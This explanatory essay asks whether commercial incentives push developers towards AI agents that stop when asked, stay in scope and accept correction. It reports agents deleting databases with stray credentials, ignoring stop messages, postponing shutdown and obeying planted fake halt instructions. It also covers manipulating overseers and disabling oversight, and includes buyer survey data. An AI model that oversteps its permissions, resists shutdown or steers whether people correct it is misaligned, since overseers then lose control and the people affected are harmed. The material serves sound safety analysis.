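# Does the market favour AI agents that stop when asked and stay in scope?

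## What it means for an agent to stop when asked, stay in scope and be corrigible

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a payment system. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an agent edits files, sends messages and moves money. The developer trains the underlying model, the deployer runs an agent built on it, and the buyer, who is often also the deployer, pays for the work. Researchers have long worried that training agents to finish tasks may also teach them to resist people who want to stop or correct them. A common reply is that no business would buy such an agent. The phrase "stops when asked" covers several properties, so how reassuring that reply is depends on which of them a business gets when it buys an agent.

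For example, a retailer might tell a coding agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent has to copy the records in batches, compare the totals, point the web shop at the new database and finally delete the old one. Halfway through the copying, the engineer in charge notices that the new database has no field for tax numbers and types "stop".

The agent is *interruptible* if it halts promptly, in a safe state, when an authorised person says stop. An authorised person is someone entitled to instruct, correct or stop the agent in that setting, here the engineer. To reach a safe state, the agent might complete or undo the current batch, write nothing more and leave the shop running on the old database. The EU AI Act likewise requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that lets them "come to a halt in a safe state". *The Law of Stop*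 (Perez, 2026) points out that the Act leaves open who may order the halt and what counts as safe.

An action is *in scope* if the task and its permissions cover the action and the data and systems it uses. Anything else is *overreach*. An agent asked to read the two databases would overreach if it used a shared password to open the payroll system. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for overreach, treats it as a problem of authorisation rather than capability, because an agent can finish the task and still do damage through steps that serve the goal but that the user never authorised. Users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer it.

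*Consultation* means that the agent itself pauses to ask for permission or clarification, for instance before it deletes the old database. It differs from stopping when asked, which the engineer initiates. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) also separates the two, listing accepting shutdown as one trait and "beeping for advice" before irreversible or ambiguous decisions as another. *Deference* is the general habit of yielding to authorised people, which includes stopping, staying in scope and asking when unsure. An agent is *corrigible* if it cooperates with correction and shutdown and does nothing to prevent them, even when its task would go better without them.

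An agent can have any one of these properties without the others. It can stop as soon as an engineer asks, after spending an hour in a payroll system outside its scope. It can also stay within the two databases it was assigned but ignore requests to stop while it copies all the records. A corrigible agent can misread its permissions, exceed them and then help undo the damage. The ability to interrupt an agent helps little if it acts quickly and without consulting anyone. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* describes a coding agent at the company PocketOS that ran into a problem and found an access token in an unrelated file. Within nine seconds, before anyone could tell it to stop, it had used the token to delete the live database and the backups on the same volume.

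### The conditions for corrigibility

The technical sense of the word comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They studied a simplified agent with a shutdown button and listed five conditions that its goals should meet. In plain words:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press. *A buyer's stop button does not cover this.*
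3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it. *A buyer's stop button does not cover this either.*
4. Any sub-agents or successors that it builds obey shutdown commands too.
5. The rest of the time, it pursues its ordinary task.

A buyer can test the stop button by pressing it, check whether any sub-agents are still running afterwards, and see every working day whether the agent does its job. But pressing the button only tests what the agent does from then on, while the requirements not to prevent the stop and not to influence whether anyone asks for it concern what the agent does beforehand.

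An agent that maximises a score can gain by influencing whether an engineer shuts it down, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a finished migration is worth 10 to the agent, a shutdown is worth *h*, and the engineer will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent's expected score is 5 + 0.5*h*. A soothing progress report would cut the probability of a press to 0.1 but lower the value of the finished migration to 9. The expected score would then be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*h*, or 8.1 + 0.1*h*, so the agent gains by sending the report whenever *h* is below 7.75. An alarming error message that also lowered the migration's value to 9 but raised the probability of a press to 0.9 would give 0.9 + 0.9*h*, so the agent gains by sending it whenever *h* is above 10.25. The agent leaves the engineer alone only when *h* is between those values, and the less value manipulation uses up, the closer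 *h* must be to 10. Soares and colleagues prove the general form of both results.

The obvious fix, compensating the agent on shutdown for whatever it would otherwise have expected to gain, also fails for two reasons. First, the agent will not give up even the smallest gain to make sure that machinery it builds responds to a stop. Second, it will use the button as insurance. If heads on a coin toss is worth 10 to it and tails nothing, it will build a small arm that presses the button on tails, because it then expects 10 instead of 5.

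The 2015 paper ended without a solution. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, has since proved that no single reward signal can satisfy all five conditions across a class of environments in which shutdown gives no reward and the agent can tamper with its own reward. He proposes five separate scores in strict order of priority: deference, keeping the shutdown switch working, truthfulness, low impact and, last, the task. He also shows that corrigibility and benefit to the user are logically independent, so a buyer can be satisfied with the results of an agent that is not corrigible. This mathematics applies to agents that maximise an explicit score. Language models that run as agents are not given such a score, so we can use the theorems to identify which pressures to look for, but not to predict how a given product behaves.

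### External control and disposition

A model on its own only produces output. Perez explains that when someone asks it to send an email, it emits a request, and a separate program with access to the email account carries it out. An *external control* is a limit that the surrounding software enforces, such as a permission, a sandbox that seals the agent off from real systems, or a process that an engineer can kill. A *disposition* is what the model tends to do, whatever software surrounds it. If the retailer's engineer revokes the agent's database password, the copying ends regardless of the model's disposition.

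It can be hard to tell from the outside whether the model or the external control has failed. In February 2026 Summer Yue told OpenClaw, an agent program on her own computer, to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she said so. According to her account, reproduced by Willison (2026), her inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting emails. Within about two minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the deletions continued and she ran to the computer. OpenClaw's documentation describes the stop as a software feature that aborts a task when the user sends a message containing only one of a fixed set of phrases. Within days, OpenClaw repaired this external control by adding phrases including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). At least two of her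 messages had therefore probably never triggered the abort, although the incident looks like a model defying three orders.

Companies tend to choose that kind of repair because they can make it quickly. After an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted data from a live database, Replit's chief executive announced a separation between test and live databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode, all of which sit outside the model (Fortune, 2025). But permissions are coarse. They control which database an agent can reach, but not whether it deletes only the records the user would want gone. At PocketOS, safeguards failed both outside the model and within it. The token allowed any action, the older interface that the agent called lacked a safety check, and the agent broke its own written rule against destructive commands that nobody had requested.

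Specialists disagree about whether to rely mainly on external controls or on the agent's own willingness to stop. Perez argues that instructions and training cannot reliably enforce a stop, so it must depend on controls that the agent cannot alter. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because an agent smarter than its makers might find a way round limits they thought were secure. They differ from Perez mainly in the kind of agent they have in mind. External control does most of what a buyer needs while an engineer can still kill the process, but the agent's willingness to stop matters more as agents get better at working around their software.

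### Why training may work against deference

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards an agent only for the result of a task. A developer might set a coding agent thousands of tasks, run automatic tests on the finished code and reinforce whatever behaviour led to a pass. A task stopped halfway earns no reward because the unfinished code fails the tests. If stops occur during training, behaviour that avoids them is therefore more likely to be reinforced. Perez cites a result by Orseau and Armstrong that a learner can come to avoid interruptions, or to seek them, unless its algorithm has particular properties. If no stops occur, the agent still learns to push past errors and dead ends, and may later treat a stop the same way. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded agent sessions. Models that carried on gave reasons including that the task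 came first and that it was nearly finished. These reasons are consistent with the training explanation but don't confirm it, because a model's stated reason may not be what drove its behaviour.

Training can also discourage an agent from asking for permission, because a question uses up a step and, with nobody there to answer, may end the attempt. An agent that uses a stray access token gets the same score as one that respects its permissions, and gets it sooner. *SNARE* (2026), which generates test scenarios for coding agents, reports that established task-completion benchmarks count runs with out-of-scope side effects as successes. A developer who trains against graders of that kind would unintentionally reward overreach. Developers can instead score a clean halt as a success, deduct points for overreach or reward a well-timed question, but someone then has to work out what lies outside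 the scope of each of those thousands of tasks, which is much harder than checking whether the code runs.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the retailer's agent halts within a second, after copying a batch of orders but before marking it as copied. When the work resumes, the batch is copied again and the shop bills customers twice. This agent obeyed, and it may well be corrigible, but it is not interruptible, because stopping it corrupted the data. Killing the process then would have done the same harm. In process plants, Perez notes, an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so operators shut down in sequence. It is better to prepare for a stop in advance, for example by copying in small batches that the database applies completely or not at all. But an agent can also use "I need to reach a safe state" as an excuse. In one session run by Biyani and colleagues, the model Kimi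 K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine and then postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". A definition of "promptly" therefore has to allow the steps that make the halt safe, but not steps that merely finish the job.

An agent may also stop for the wrong person. If one of the customer records contains the sentence "the human overseer has requested an emergency halt", the agent might read it and quit. Such an agent would presumably stop for the engineer too, so it passes the test for interruptibility, but it lacks deference, which is owed to authorised people and not to anyone who can write in a file. Biyani and colleagues planted such sentences in data files, code and query results. Gemini 3.1 Pro halted at 26 of the 32 it encountered and Grok 4.6 at 15, while Qwen 3.8 27B halted at none. The models that obeyed genuine stops most reliably were generally also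 the easiest to fool. A false stop can do more damage than lost time. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. To be usefully interruptible, an agent needs a way to check who is speaking, such as the signature check that *ShutdownMod* gave agents in its main tests.

An agent can consult constantly without being interruptible. It might ask before every batch but keep copying when the engineer writes "stop". A buyer could easily miss this in a trial, because the frequent questions give an impression of control. But the engineer controls only the points the agent chooses to raise, and it may never ask about the missing tax field.

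The hardest agent to classify always stops at once and cleanly when asked, but arranges its work so that nobody sees a reason to ask. Suppose such an agent is migrating a database. It reports that the totals match, leaves out that a field is missing, and schedules the deletion of the old database for three in the morning. This agent is interruptible, may be in scope throughout, and would pass every test of the stop button. It is not corrigible, because it influences whether anyone asks it to stop. But good work also has that effect, since an agent that migrates the data properly gives nobody a reason to intervene. Soares and colleagues concede that an action which makes a shutdown less likely need not be manipulative. A workable test is whether the engineer would still have let the agent continue after seeing everything it knew. To apply this test, the buyer needs complete records of the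 work, which a stop button does not supply. Experiments suggest that the worry is more than theoretical. Perez cites studies in which models covertly disabled oversight mechanisms and later denied it, though he adds that the scenarios were stylised, that the models often suspected a test, and that nobody knows how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

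## The argument that the market favours deferential agents

People who reply that no business would buy a disobedient agent usually do so in a sentence or two. Spelled out, their argument has five premises:

1. Buyers prefer agents that stop when asked and stay in scope, and they pay for those qualities.
2. Liability and insurance make overreach costly to the companies that sell or deploy agents.
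3. These costs reach the developer's choice of what to reward in training.
4. The behaviour that the developer then rewards is corrigibility, or it generalises to corrigibility.
5. The settings that matter most have such buyers and such liability.

If all five hold, developers have a commercial reason to train corrigible agents wherever a disobedient one would do the most harm.

Suppose the agent migrating the retailer's database deletes customer records that nobody told it to touch. The retailer switches to a rival product, and the company that sold the agent faces a claim for damages and a higher insurance premium. That company complains to the developer of the underlying model, which starts penalising unauthorised deletions in training. The retrained model learns to defer more generally to the people in charge, including when they want to correct it or shut it down. The operator of a power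 grid is as demanding a customer as the retailer and has as much to lose in court.

Buyers' preferences and liability can partly substitute for each other. A buyer who cares little about overreach may still want a deferential agent if its insurer charges more without one, and a buyer who fears for its own data will want one even where courts enforce liability weakly. The argument's other premises have no such substitute. If the developer responds to complaints by tightening the permissions around the model, the model's disposition doesn't change. An agent trained only to halt cleanly may still arrange its work so that nobody sees a reason to halt it. And good behaviour in office software gives little reassurance if the dangerous deployments are elsewhere.

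The argument makes a modest claim if it concludes only that commercial pressure favours deference, so that a developer who trains for it gains customers. It needs much stronger premises to conclude that this pressure makes government intervention unnecessary, because deference would then have to be profitable in the worst cases as well as the ordinary ones.

### Who makes the argument

Daniela Amodei, president and co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made this argument at Stanford's business school in 2026. In the transcript published by McDowell (2026), a student asked how she managed the tension between safety and revenue, and she replied that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which "are not looking to have models that are unsafe" and are right to be risk averse. "It's actually really good for business to be safe," she said. The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic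 co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026) describes her as pushing back on the question's premise.

Amodei's two examples of what customers do not want were a model that makes up more facts and a model that produces harmful output. Both are faults in what a model writes, and they mostly hurt the customer who relies on it. The same customers plausibly want agents that stop when asked and stay in scope, since an unpredictable agent can do more damage than an unpredictable chatbot, but her examples do not show this. Amodei has an interest in her claim, because her company sells safety as one of its strengths, but she also hears what large customers ask for.

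She then qualified the slogan. Safety and revenue had been fully aligned "until pretty recently", she said, but models now improve so fast that there is a tension over timing. Anthropic had held back its Mythos class of model because of its potential for cyber warfare, but customers still wanted it, and she called telling them to wait "uncomfortable". The danger in that case was misuse, not disobedience, but the episode still shows that risk-averse customers can want a product that its own developer considers unsafe to release. These customers expected to benefit from the model, while much of the harm would have fallen on whoever ran vulnerable software.

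Her brother Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related argument about rival developers. According to Time's *Inside Anthropic*, he believes that the way his company competes can start a "race to the top" on safety. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, credits the company's focus on safety with helping it to win over big business. This fits the first premise, but customers may choose Claude for other reasons, and only evidence from buyers can show which reasons mattered. In February 2026, however, Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder, as Fortune (2026) reports. Both siblings can be right, because customers can value a safe product while the work of making it safe takes time and staff that a less careful rival spends on something else. The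 market therefore favours safety only if it is worth more to customers than that work costs.

Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)* recounts a talk in which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wrote a standard textbook on AI, imagined a household robot looking after hungry children. The fridge is empty, and the robot notices the family cat. A screen behind Russell showed the headline "Deranged Robot Cooks Kitty for Family Dinner". His remedy is a robot that starts out unsure of what people want and therefore calls a parent to consult them.

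A headline like that would probably frighten buyers away from household robots in general, so every manufacturer has a reason to prevent it. But a manufacturer that tests less keeps all the money it saves, while it would bear only its own share of the industry's lost sales. Fear of a shared disaster therefore gives manufacturers a stronger reason to agree on common standards than to be careful alone.

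The cat example is also unusually favourable to the market argument, because the robot's owner is the victim, sees the harm the same evening and knows which machine did it. This is not true of two other robots in Russell's talk. One delays a plane so that its owner can keep a dinner plan. The owner may be delighted, and the stranded passengers are not the manufacturer's customers. The other abandons its family to help impoverished people in Sudan. Hardly anyone would buy it, even though it might do more good than any robot on sale. Buyers reward loyalty to themselves. That overlaps with deference as long as the authorised people are the buyer and its staff, but it gives little protection to anyone else.

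### When customers, courts and regulators make products safer

Commercial incentives make many ordinary products safer, and economists have worked out roughly when. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield applied that work to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written while all three were at OpenAI. In their account, customers push a company towards safety if the company knows how safe its product is, customers can find this out too, and they respond by refusing unsafe products or paying less for them. The threat of lawsuits, new regulation and a damaged reputation adds to the pressure on any company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years. With perfect information and well-functioning markets, companies would spend as much on safety as society would want.

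Askell and colleagues then explain why AI companies may fall short of that. Customers cannot judge the safety of aviation software by examining it, and a neural network is at least as hard to judge. They can wait to see which products cause accidents, but that is a poor strategy when an accident may be catastrophic or irreversible. The developer may not know how safe its system is either, and a company that is wrongly confident in its system will spend too little on safety without realising it.

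Harm to people who never bought the product, which economists call a negative externality, is a separate problem. Askell and colleagues cite Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Buyers worry about such a fault for their family's sake, but a pedestrian in front of the car had no say in the purchase. The same reasoning explains why a company might ask for regulation of its own products, as Microsoft did for facial recognition. Safeguards against misuse of that technology can cost a company more than they bring in if nobody can hold it liable. Some harms may also be too large for the company or its insurer to pay for, and once the damages exceed what the company owns, larger damages no longer add to the threat of a lawsuit.

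An agent's autonomy can make it hard to hold anyone liable for what it does. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's instruction was general and lawful, the developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool, and no one can sue the agent. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat an agent's safety architecture as evidence of how much care the user and developer took. If courts did so, deference would be more valuable to developers, because a record of reliable stopping could help their defence.

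Regulation can make up for weak pressure from customers and weak liability, but regulators need much of the same information that customers lack. Askell and colleagues also warn that companies may relocate to avoid national rules. When they wrote, governments had hardly any rules aimed at AI, but the EU has since passed its AI Act, which includes the stop requirement for high-risk systems.

Competition can undo these incentives even where they exist. Suppose several companies are building similar systems and the first to finish gains the most. If one cuts its safety testing to move faster, its chance of winning rises and its rivals' chances fall, so they have a reason to cut testing too. Once they all do, their competitive positions are roughly what they would have been had they all been careful, but every product is more dangerous. Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they do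 not generally race like this. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make safety failures expensive enough in that industry to maintain a minimum level of safety.

They acknowledge that the result depends on an advantage to being first, which may be weak or absent in AI because later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they do not believe but regard as something like a worst case. Their analysis therefore shows when the market argument would fail, but not that it has failed. It is also about safety in general, so it does not settle whether the kind of safety that customers reward is corrigibility.

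### What deference is worth: an invented example

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much the market's preference for deferential agents depends on who bears the loss when an agent oversteps its scope. An ordinary agent oversteps once in 2,000 tasks, and a deferential agent does so once in 10,000. Each overstep costs somebody $50,000. The deferential agent pauses more often to ask, and the delay costs the buyer $5 a task.

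The deferential agent avoids 1/2,000 − 1/10,000 = 0.0004 overreaches per task. At $50,000 each, this saves $20 a task for whoever would have borne the loss. If the buyer and seller together bear a share *s* of the loss, deference saves them 20*s* dollars a task and costs them $5, so they come out ahead only when *s* is above a quarter.

| Share of the loss borne by buyer and seller | Loss avoided per task | Cost of delay per task | Net gain from deference |
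|---|---|---|---|
| All | $20 | $5 | $15 |
| Half | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| A quarter | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| A tenth | $2 | $5 | −$3 |

How buyer and seller split their share of the loss matters less than how much falls on everyone else, because the price can adjust to the split. A buyer who bears the whole loss would pay up to $15 more per task for the deferential agent. A seller who bears it could cut the price by $5 to make up for the delay and still be $15 better off. In the bottom row, choosing the ordinary agent makes buyer and seller together $3 a task better off and everyone else $18 worse off.

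Legal liability is not enough to raise the share if the losses are very uneven. Suppose that one overreach in 1,000 costs $40 million and the rest cost about $10,000 each, which keeps the average close to $50,000. The buyer and seller are liable for the full loss but can pay no more than $1 million between them. Their expected payment is only about $11,000 per overreach, so deference saves them $4.40 a task. That is less than the delay costs, so they would choose the ordinary agent.

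The calculation also assumes that the buyer knows the two error rates. A buyer might try each agent on 1,000 tasks. The ordinary agent would complete the trial without overreaching about 61% of the time, and the deferential one about 90% of the time, so the buyer could infer little from a clean trial about which kind of agent it has. But the buyer would notice the delay on the first day. Buyers who rely on their own experience will tend to undervalue deference unless someone pools many buyers' records.

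Overreach is the only misbehaviour that costs the buyer money in this model. An agent that always stays in scope but quietly discourages people from correcting it would cost the buyer nothing extra, and it might even save the $5. The model therefore supports paying for agents that stay in scope and ask when unsure, but it gives no separate reason to pay for corrigibility.

### The case that competition selects against deference

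Some researchers expect the market to favour less deferential agents. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) says natural selection operates on anything, living or not, that meets three conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. He argues that AI agents meet all three. They differ in their goals and in how well they plan, and developers build new agents from old ones and imitate whatever sells.

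Usefulness helps an agent to spread, and Hendrycks puts it first in his list of traits that competition may favour. But the list also includes merely seeming useful, gaining influence and being hard to switch off. He asks the reader to imagine one AI that is easy to deactivate and another that a company has tied closely into its daily operations. The first is much more likely to be deactivated. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company has 100 agents of each kind and every year retires 30% of the first kind and 10% of the second. After five years it has 17 of the first kind and 59 of the second, so nearly four in five of the remaining agents are hard to switch off, even though nobody at the company ever preferred such agents.

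The market argument has a real gap because it mostly concerns the purchase, not what happens afterwards. Sellers have a reason to make their agents hard to replace. Askell and colleagues list the ability to make switching costly for users among the advantages of being first to market. Still, an agent that is hard to replace need not resist being stopped. A payroll program can be very hard to do without and still shut down immediately when told to. Dependence on an agent makes people reluctant to stop it, which weakens their control without changing the agent's disposition.

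Hendrycks also expects competition to loosen the constraints on what agents may do. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so a company using the second kind will sometimes win business that a company using the first cannot. He expects oversight to fade too, because people who check an agent's work carefully for months or years and correct nothing will come to see checking as a waste of money. The invented error rates show why this is plausible. A business that gives the ordinary agent 100 tasks a month would see one overreach in about 20 months, so in most months the person who watches it would have nothing to report.

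Hendrycks's historical evidence is weaker. He describes a shift from Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 using explicit rules that people could inspect, to deep-learning systems such as AlphaZero, which taught itself the game and whose reasoning is obscure. Companies gave up transparency and mathematical guarantees for performance, and he concludes that the desire for performance outweighs the economic incentives for safety. But an operator can switch off AlphaZero as easily as Deep Blue. The history shows that buyers will accept a system they do not understand, not that they will accept one they cannot stop. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the same case about pressure to reduce human oversight, but it draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper and adds little independent support.

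The direction of selection depends on what buyers choose. If they drop agents that overstep, selection favours agents that stay in scope, just as breeding from the calmest dogs produces calmer dogs. Hendrycks's wording allows for this, since his less scrupulous agent takes the risk of getting caught only "if the fines do not exceed the profits". That is close to the condition in the cost model. He and the defenders of the market argument largely agree about the mechanism but differ over how often the people who choose an agent will notice the harm it does and bear the consequences.

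Amodei and Hendrycks may also be describing different periods. Amodei is talking about present customers, who have seen models make mistakes and want them under control. Hendrycks is mainly concerned with later agents that rarely need correcting, and he calls his scenario speculative. Suppose that better training makes both agents in the model ten times more reliable, so that the ordinary one oversteps once in 20,000 tasks and the deferential one once in 100,000. If each overreach still costs $50,000, deference prevents only $2 of losses per task. That is less than the $5 cost of the delay, so deference no longer pays even when buyer and seller bear the entire loss. It would pay again if the average overreach cost more than $125,000. That could well happen, because businesses give reliable agents more to do, and Hendrycks expects them to hand over bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.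 Whether buyers keep paying for deference therefore depends on whether the cost of an overreach rises faster than the agents' error rates fall.

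## What business buyers ask for and pay for

The market argument's first premise is that buyers prefer agents that stop when asked and stay in scope, and pay for those qualities. Most of the evidence on what buyers want comes from surveys. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' *From the Edge to the Core* covers which tasks businesses give to agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, asked what happens when an agent exceeds its scope. Three other organisations asked whether businesses could stop an AI system: ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff; Wolters Kluwer, in its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026); and Kiteworks, in its *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025) and *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026).

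| Survey | Who answered | When | Who paid, and what they sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services | 603 people involved in technology decisions | July 2025 | Workato (software that connects and governs agents) and Amazon Web Services (cloud computing) |
| Kiteworks, first survey | 225 security, IT and risk leaders | Late 2025 | Kiteworks (controls on sensitive data) |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | Token Security (access control for agents) |
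| ISACA | 681 audit, security and privacy professionals in Europe | February 2026 | ISACA (training and certificates) |
| Wolters Kluwer | 230 US bankers | April 2026 | Wolters Kluwer (compliance products) |
| Kiteworks, second survey | 459 security, compliance and technology professionals | Spring 2026 | Kiteworks |

### Which tasks businesses give to agents

Only 6% of the Harvard respondents said their organisation fully trusted agents to run core processes end to end, such as purchasing, from finding a supplier to paying it. Another 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, 39% with supervised or less central work, and 8% not at all.

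Amplitude, a software company that the Harvard researchers interviewed, took this cautious approach. It gave its first agent seven simple jobs on the IT help desk, such as adding new users to online teams, which made up 40% of the help desk's requests. A disobedient agent could do little harm in these jobs, so Amplitude got much of the benefit without needing to know how deferential the agent was.

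These figures give the market argument some support. If nine in ten businesses keep agents away from their core processes, a developer whose agents earned more trust could sell much more work. But businesses may distrust agents for reasons unrelated to obedience. For example, a business would be unlikely to trust an agent with payments if it got a fifth of the invoices wrong, even if it always stopped when asked. The Harvard respondents most often named cybersecurity and privacy (31%) and output quality (23%) as challenges.

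The Cloud Security Alliance asked more directly about control. Of its respondents, 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but have a person review riskier ones, 24% keep a person involved in most tasks, and 13% run agents with full autonomy. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% require a person to approve the action, 24% require a log entry and only 11% block the action automatically. These businesses want to be consulted before risky steps, which supports the first premise, at least as a statement of policy. Usage records are a better guide to how closely people supervise agents in practice. The approval rule also works only if the agent or the software around it recognises that the action is out of scope.

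### Whether businesses could stop an agent

In a Kiteworks survey, 60% of organisations reported having no kill switch, meaning a control that shuts an agent down quickly. Kiteworks wrote in 2025 that these organisations cannot terminate a misbehaving agent, but a company without a kill switch may still be able to revoke the agent's passwords or end its process by hand, which is slower and easier to get wrong. More of the respondents had arranged to watch their agents than to stop them. While 59% kept a person in the loop and 58% monitored agents continuously, 40% had a kill switch and 37% could technically restrict an agent to its authorised purpose.

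Kiteworks concluded from its second survey that the gap had widened. This conclusion is hard to rely on because the report gives the share of organisations with a kill switch as 30% in one place and 21% in another, and the two surveys questioned different groups of people. A more useful finding is that 23% of organisations with AI in production had never tested whether they could terminate an agent.

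ISACA asked how quickly an organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. In Europe, 59% of respondents did not know, and 21% said it would take half an hour at most. A privacy officer may not know when an engineer in the same organisation does, so the 59% does not show how many organisations are unable to halt a system quickly. Not knowing still matters in an emergency, though, and in ISACA's wider poll only 12% had a documented shutdown process that they tested regularly.

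The Wolters Kluwer survey shows that many bankers worry about stopping AI, but not how many banks could do it. The company asked bankers in which of four areas of incident response their bank was *least* prepared. Kill switches drew 34% of the answers and reporting AI failures to regulators drew 38%. American Banker added the two figures together in its headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. But bankers had to choose an area even if their bank had an excellent kill switch, and a bank that chose regulatory reporting may have no kill switch either.

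Two later estimates add to the range. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* describes an August 2026 report that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates prepared for the security company Cequence. In that report, 65% of the businesses surveyed had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, including 29% that suffered measurable harm and 36% that caught the problem in time. Only 32% could detect and contain such an action automatically within minutes, while about 55% needed hours and manual work. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026), written by the market research firm's head of content marketing, reports that 35% of security leaders cannot shut down a rogue agent.

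Between a third and four-fifths of businesses lack a way to stop an agent, depending on the survey question. The exact share is unknown, but the surveys all show that many businesses run agents without a fast, tested way to stop them.

### How the sponsors may tilt the answers

A company that sells controls gains if readers believe that businesses want control over agents but don't yet have it. Surveys that such companies pay for are therefore likely to show this gap, whether or not buyers would pay to close it. Token Security financed the Cloud Security Alliance survey and helped write the questions. Workato, which sells orchestration, concludes in its foreword to the Harvard report that "trusted orchestration" will power the next wave of change.

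ISACA doesn't sell kill switches, although it does train and certify the professionals it advises companies to hire. Its respondents described a similar lack of preparation, so sponsorship is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The results also depend on who was asked. Outside the Harvard survey, most respondents work in security, risk or compliance. Their job is to worry about control, while the manager who decides to buy an agent may care more about what it saves. Specialists also don't always know how much control they have. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% were highly confident that they could see all their agents, but 82% had discovered in the past year agents they hadn't known about.

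### Unmet demand or weak demand

Businesses that say they want control still deploy agents they cannot stop. They may be willing to pay for control that sellers do not yet offer in a usable form, or they may want control only while it costs them little. Developers can make money from the unmet demand in the first case, but not from the weak demand in the second.

The products are new, which suggests that demand has gone unmet. IDC dates the first platforms designed for building and governing agents to late 2025, so businesses that deployed agents earlier had less to choose from. In Kiteworks' first survey, 34% of respondents planned to add a kill switch, and in its second, 43% named AI security and governance as their top investment priority. Plans are weaker evidence of demand than purchases, however, and Kiteworks itself estimates that companies complete only 60–70% of the security projects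 they plan.

Businesses may also be waiting for a safer way to stop AI agents. Sultan Meghji, who runs a technology consultancy, told American Banker that taking an AI system offline in the middle of payments or fraud screening, with nothing to replace it, is itself an operational incident. He recommends first slowing the system down, then restricting what it can do, then bringing in a person, and only then stopping it completely. A bank that can only switch a system off outright might reasonably hesitate to do so, but still pay for an agent that can halt in a safe state.

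On the other hand, a basic stop does not require a new product. A business can decide who may stop an agent, write down how to revoke its access and practise doing it. The small number that have tested their procedures therefore suggests weak demand. So does the speed of adoption. In the Harvard survey, only 12% considered their risk and governance controls fully ready for agents in core processes, but 86% expected to invest more in agents and 72% agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks. Most of these businesses still limited agents to minor tasks, so they were not necessarily reckless, but they kept spending despite the missing controls.

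Often one person buys an agent and another has to control it, which can make demand for control look weaker than it is. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Most of their organisations had agents in core systems, but divided the responsibility for how those agents log in and what they can reach. If a sales department gets the savings from an agent and the security team deals with the damage, the sales department has little reason to spend its own budget on a better way to stop the agent. The company as a whole might gain from buying one, but the developer sees only what the sales department orders.

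### Contracts, prices and cancelled projects

Contracts would help show which explanation is right. A buyer who cared about interruption could require an agent to halt within a set time, define what counts as a safe state and make the supplier test the stop regularly. Wolters Kluwer advises banks to demand performance monitoring, notice when a model's behaviour drifts and the right to audit. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the company, told American Banker that banks need to press their suppliers for kill switches and that some contracts need a complete rewrite. Her advice suggests that many banks lack such terms, but it doesn't show whether suppliers refused them, which would indicate unmet demand, or whether the banks never asked.

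Businesses pay to control AI, but much of that spending does not reward developers for making models deferential. Kroll, a risk consultancy, found that organisations devote an average of 13% of their AI budgets to testing the models or to using AI to test their security controls. IDC's list of platforms for building and governing agents includes products from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow. A business that pays for permissions, monitoring and an external kill switch has less reason to pay extra for a model that would stay in scope without them. Demand for control could therefore grow quickly while developers gain little from training their models to defer.

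Price comparisons would be more informative if they separated deference from other differences between products. An experiment could do this by offering purchasing managers pairs of agents that differ in price, speed and rate of overreach. Researchers could carry out one of each manager's choices with real money, to give managers a reason to answer truthfully. In the invented example above, a buyer who bears the whole loss should be willing to pay up to $15 more per task for the deferential agent. If managers who could see the overreach rates would pay only $1 more, demand for deference would be weak. If they would pay close to $15 more, but a second group who could not see the rates would pay only $1 more, the problem would be that buyers in the market lack the information they need.

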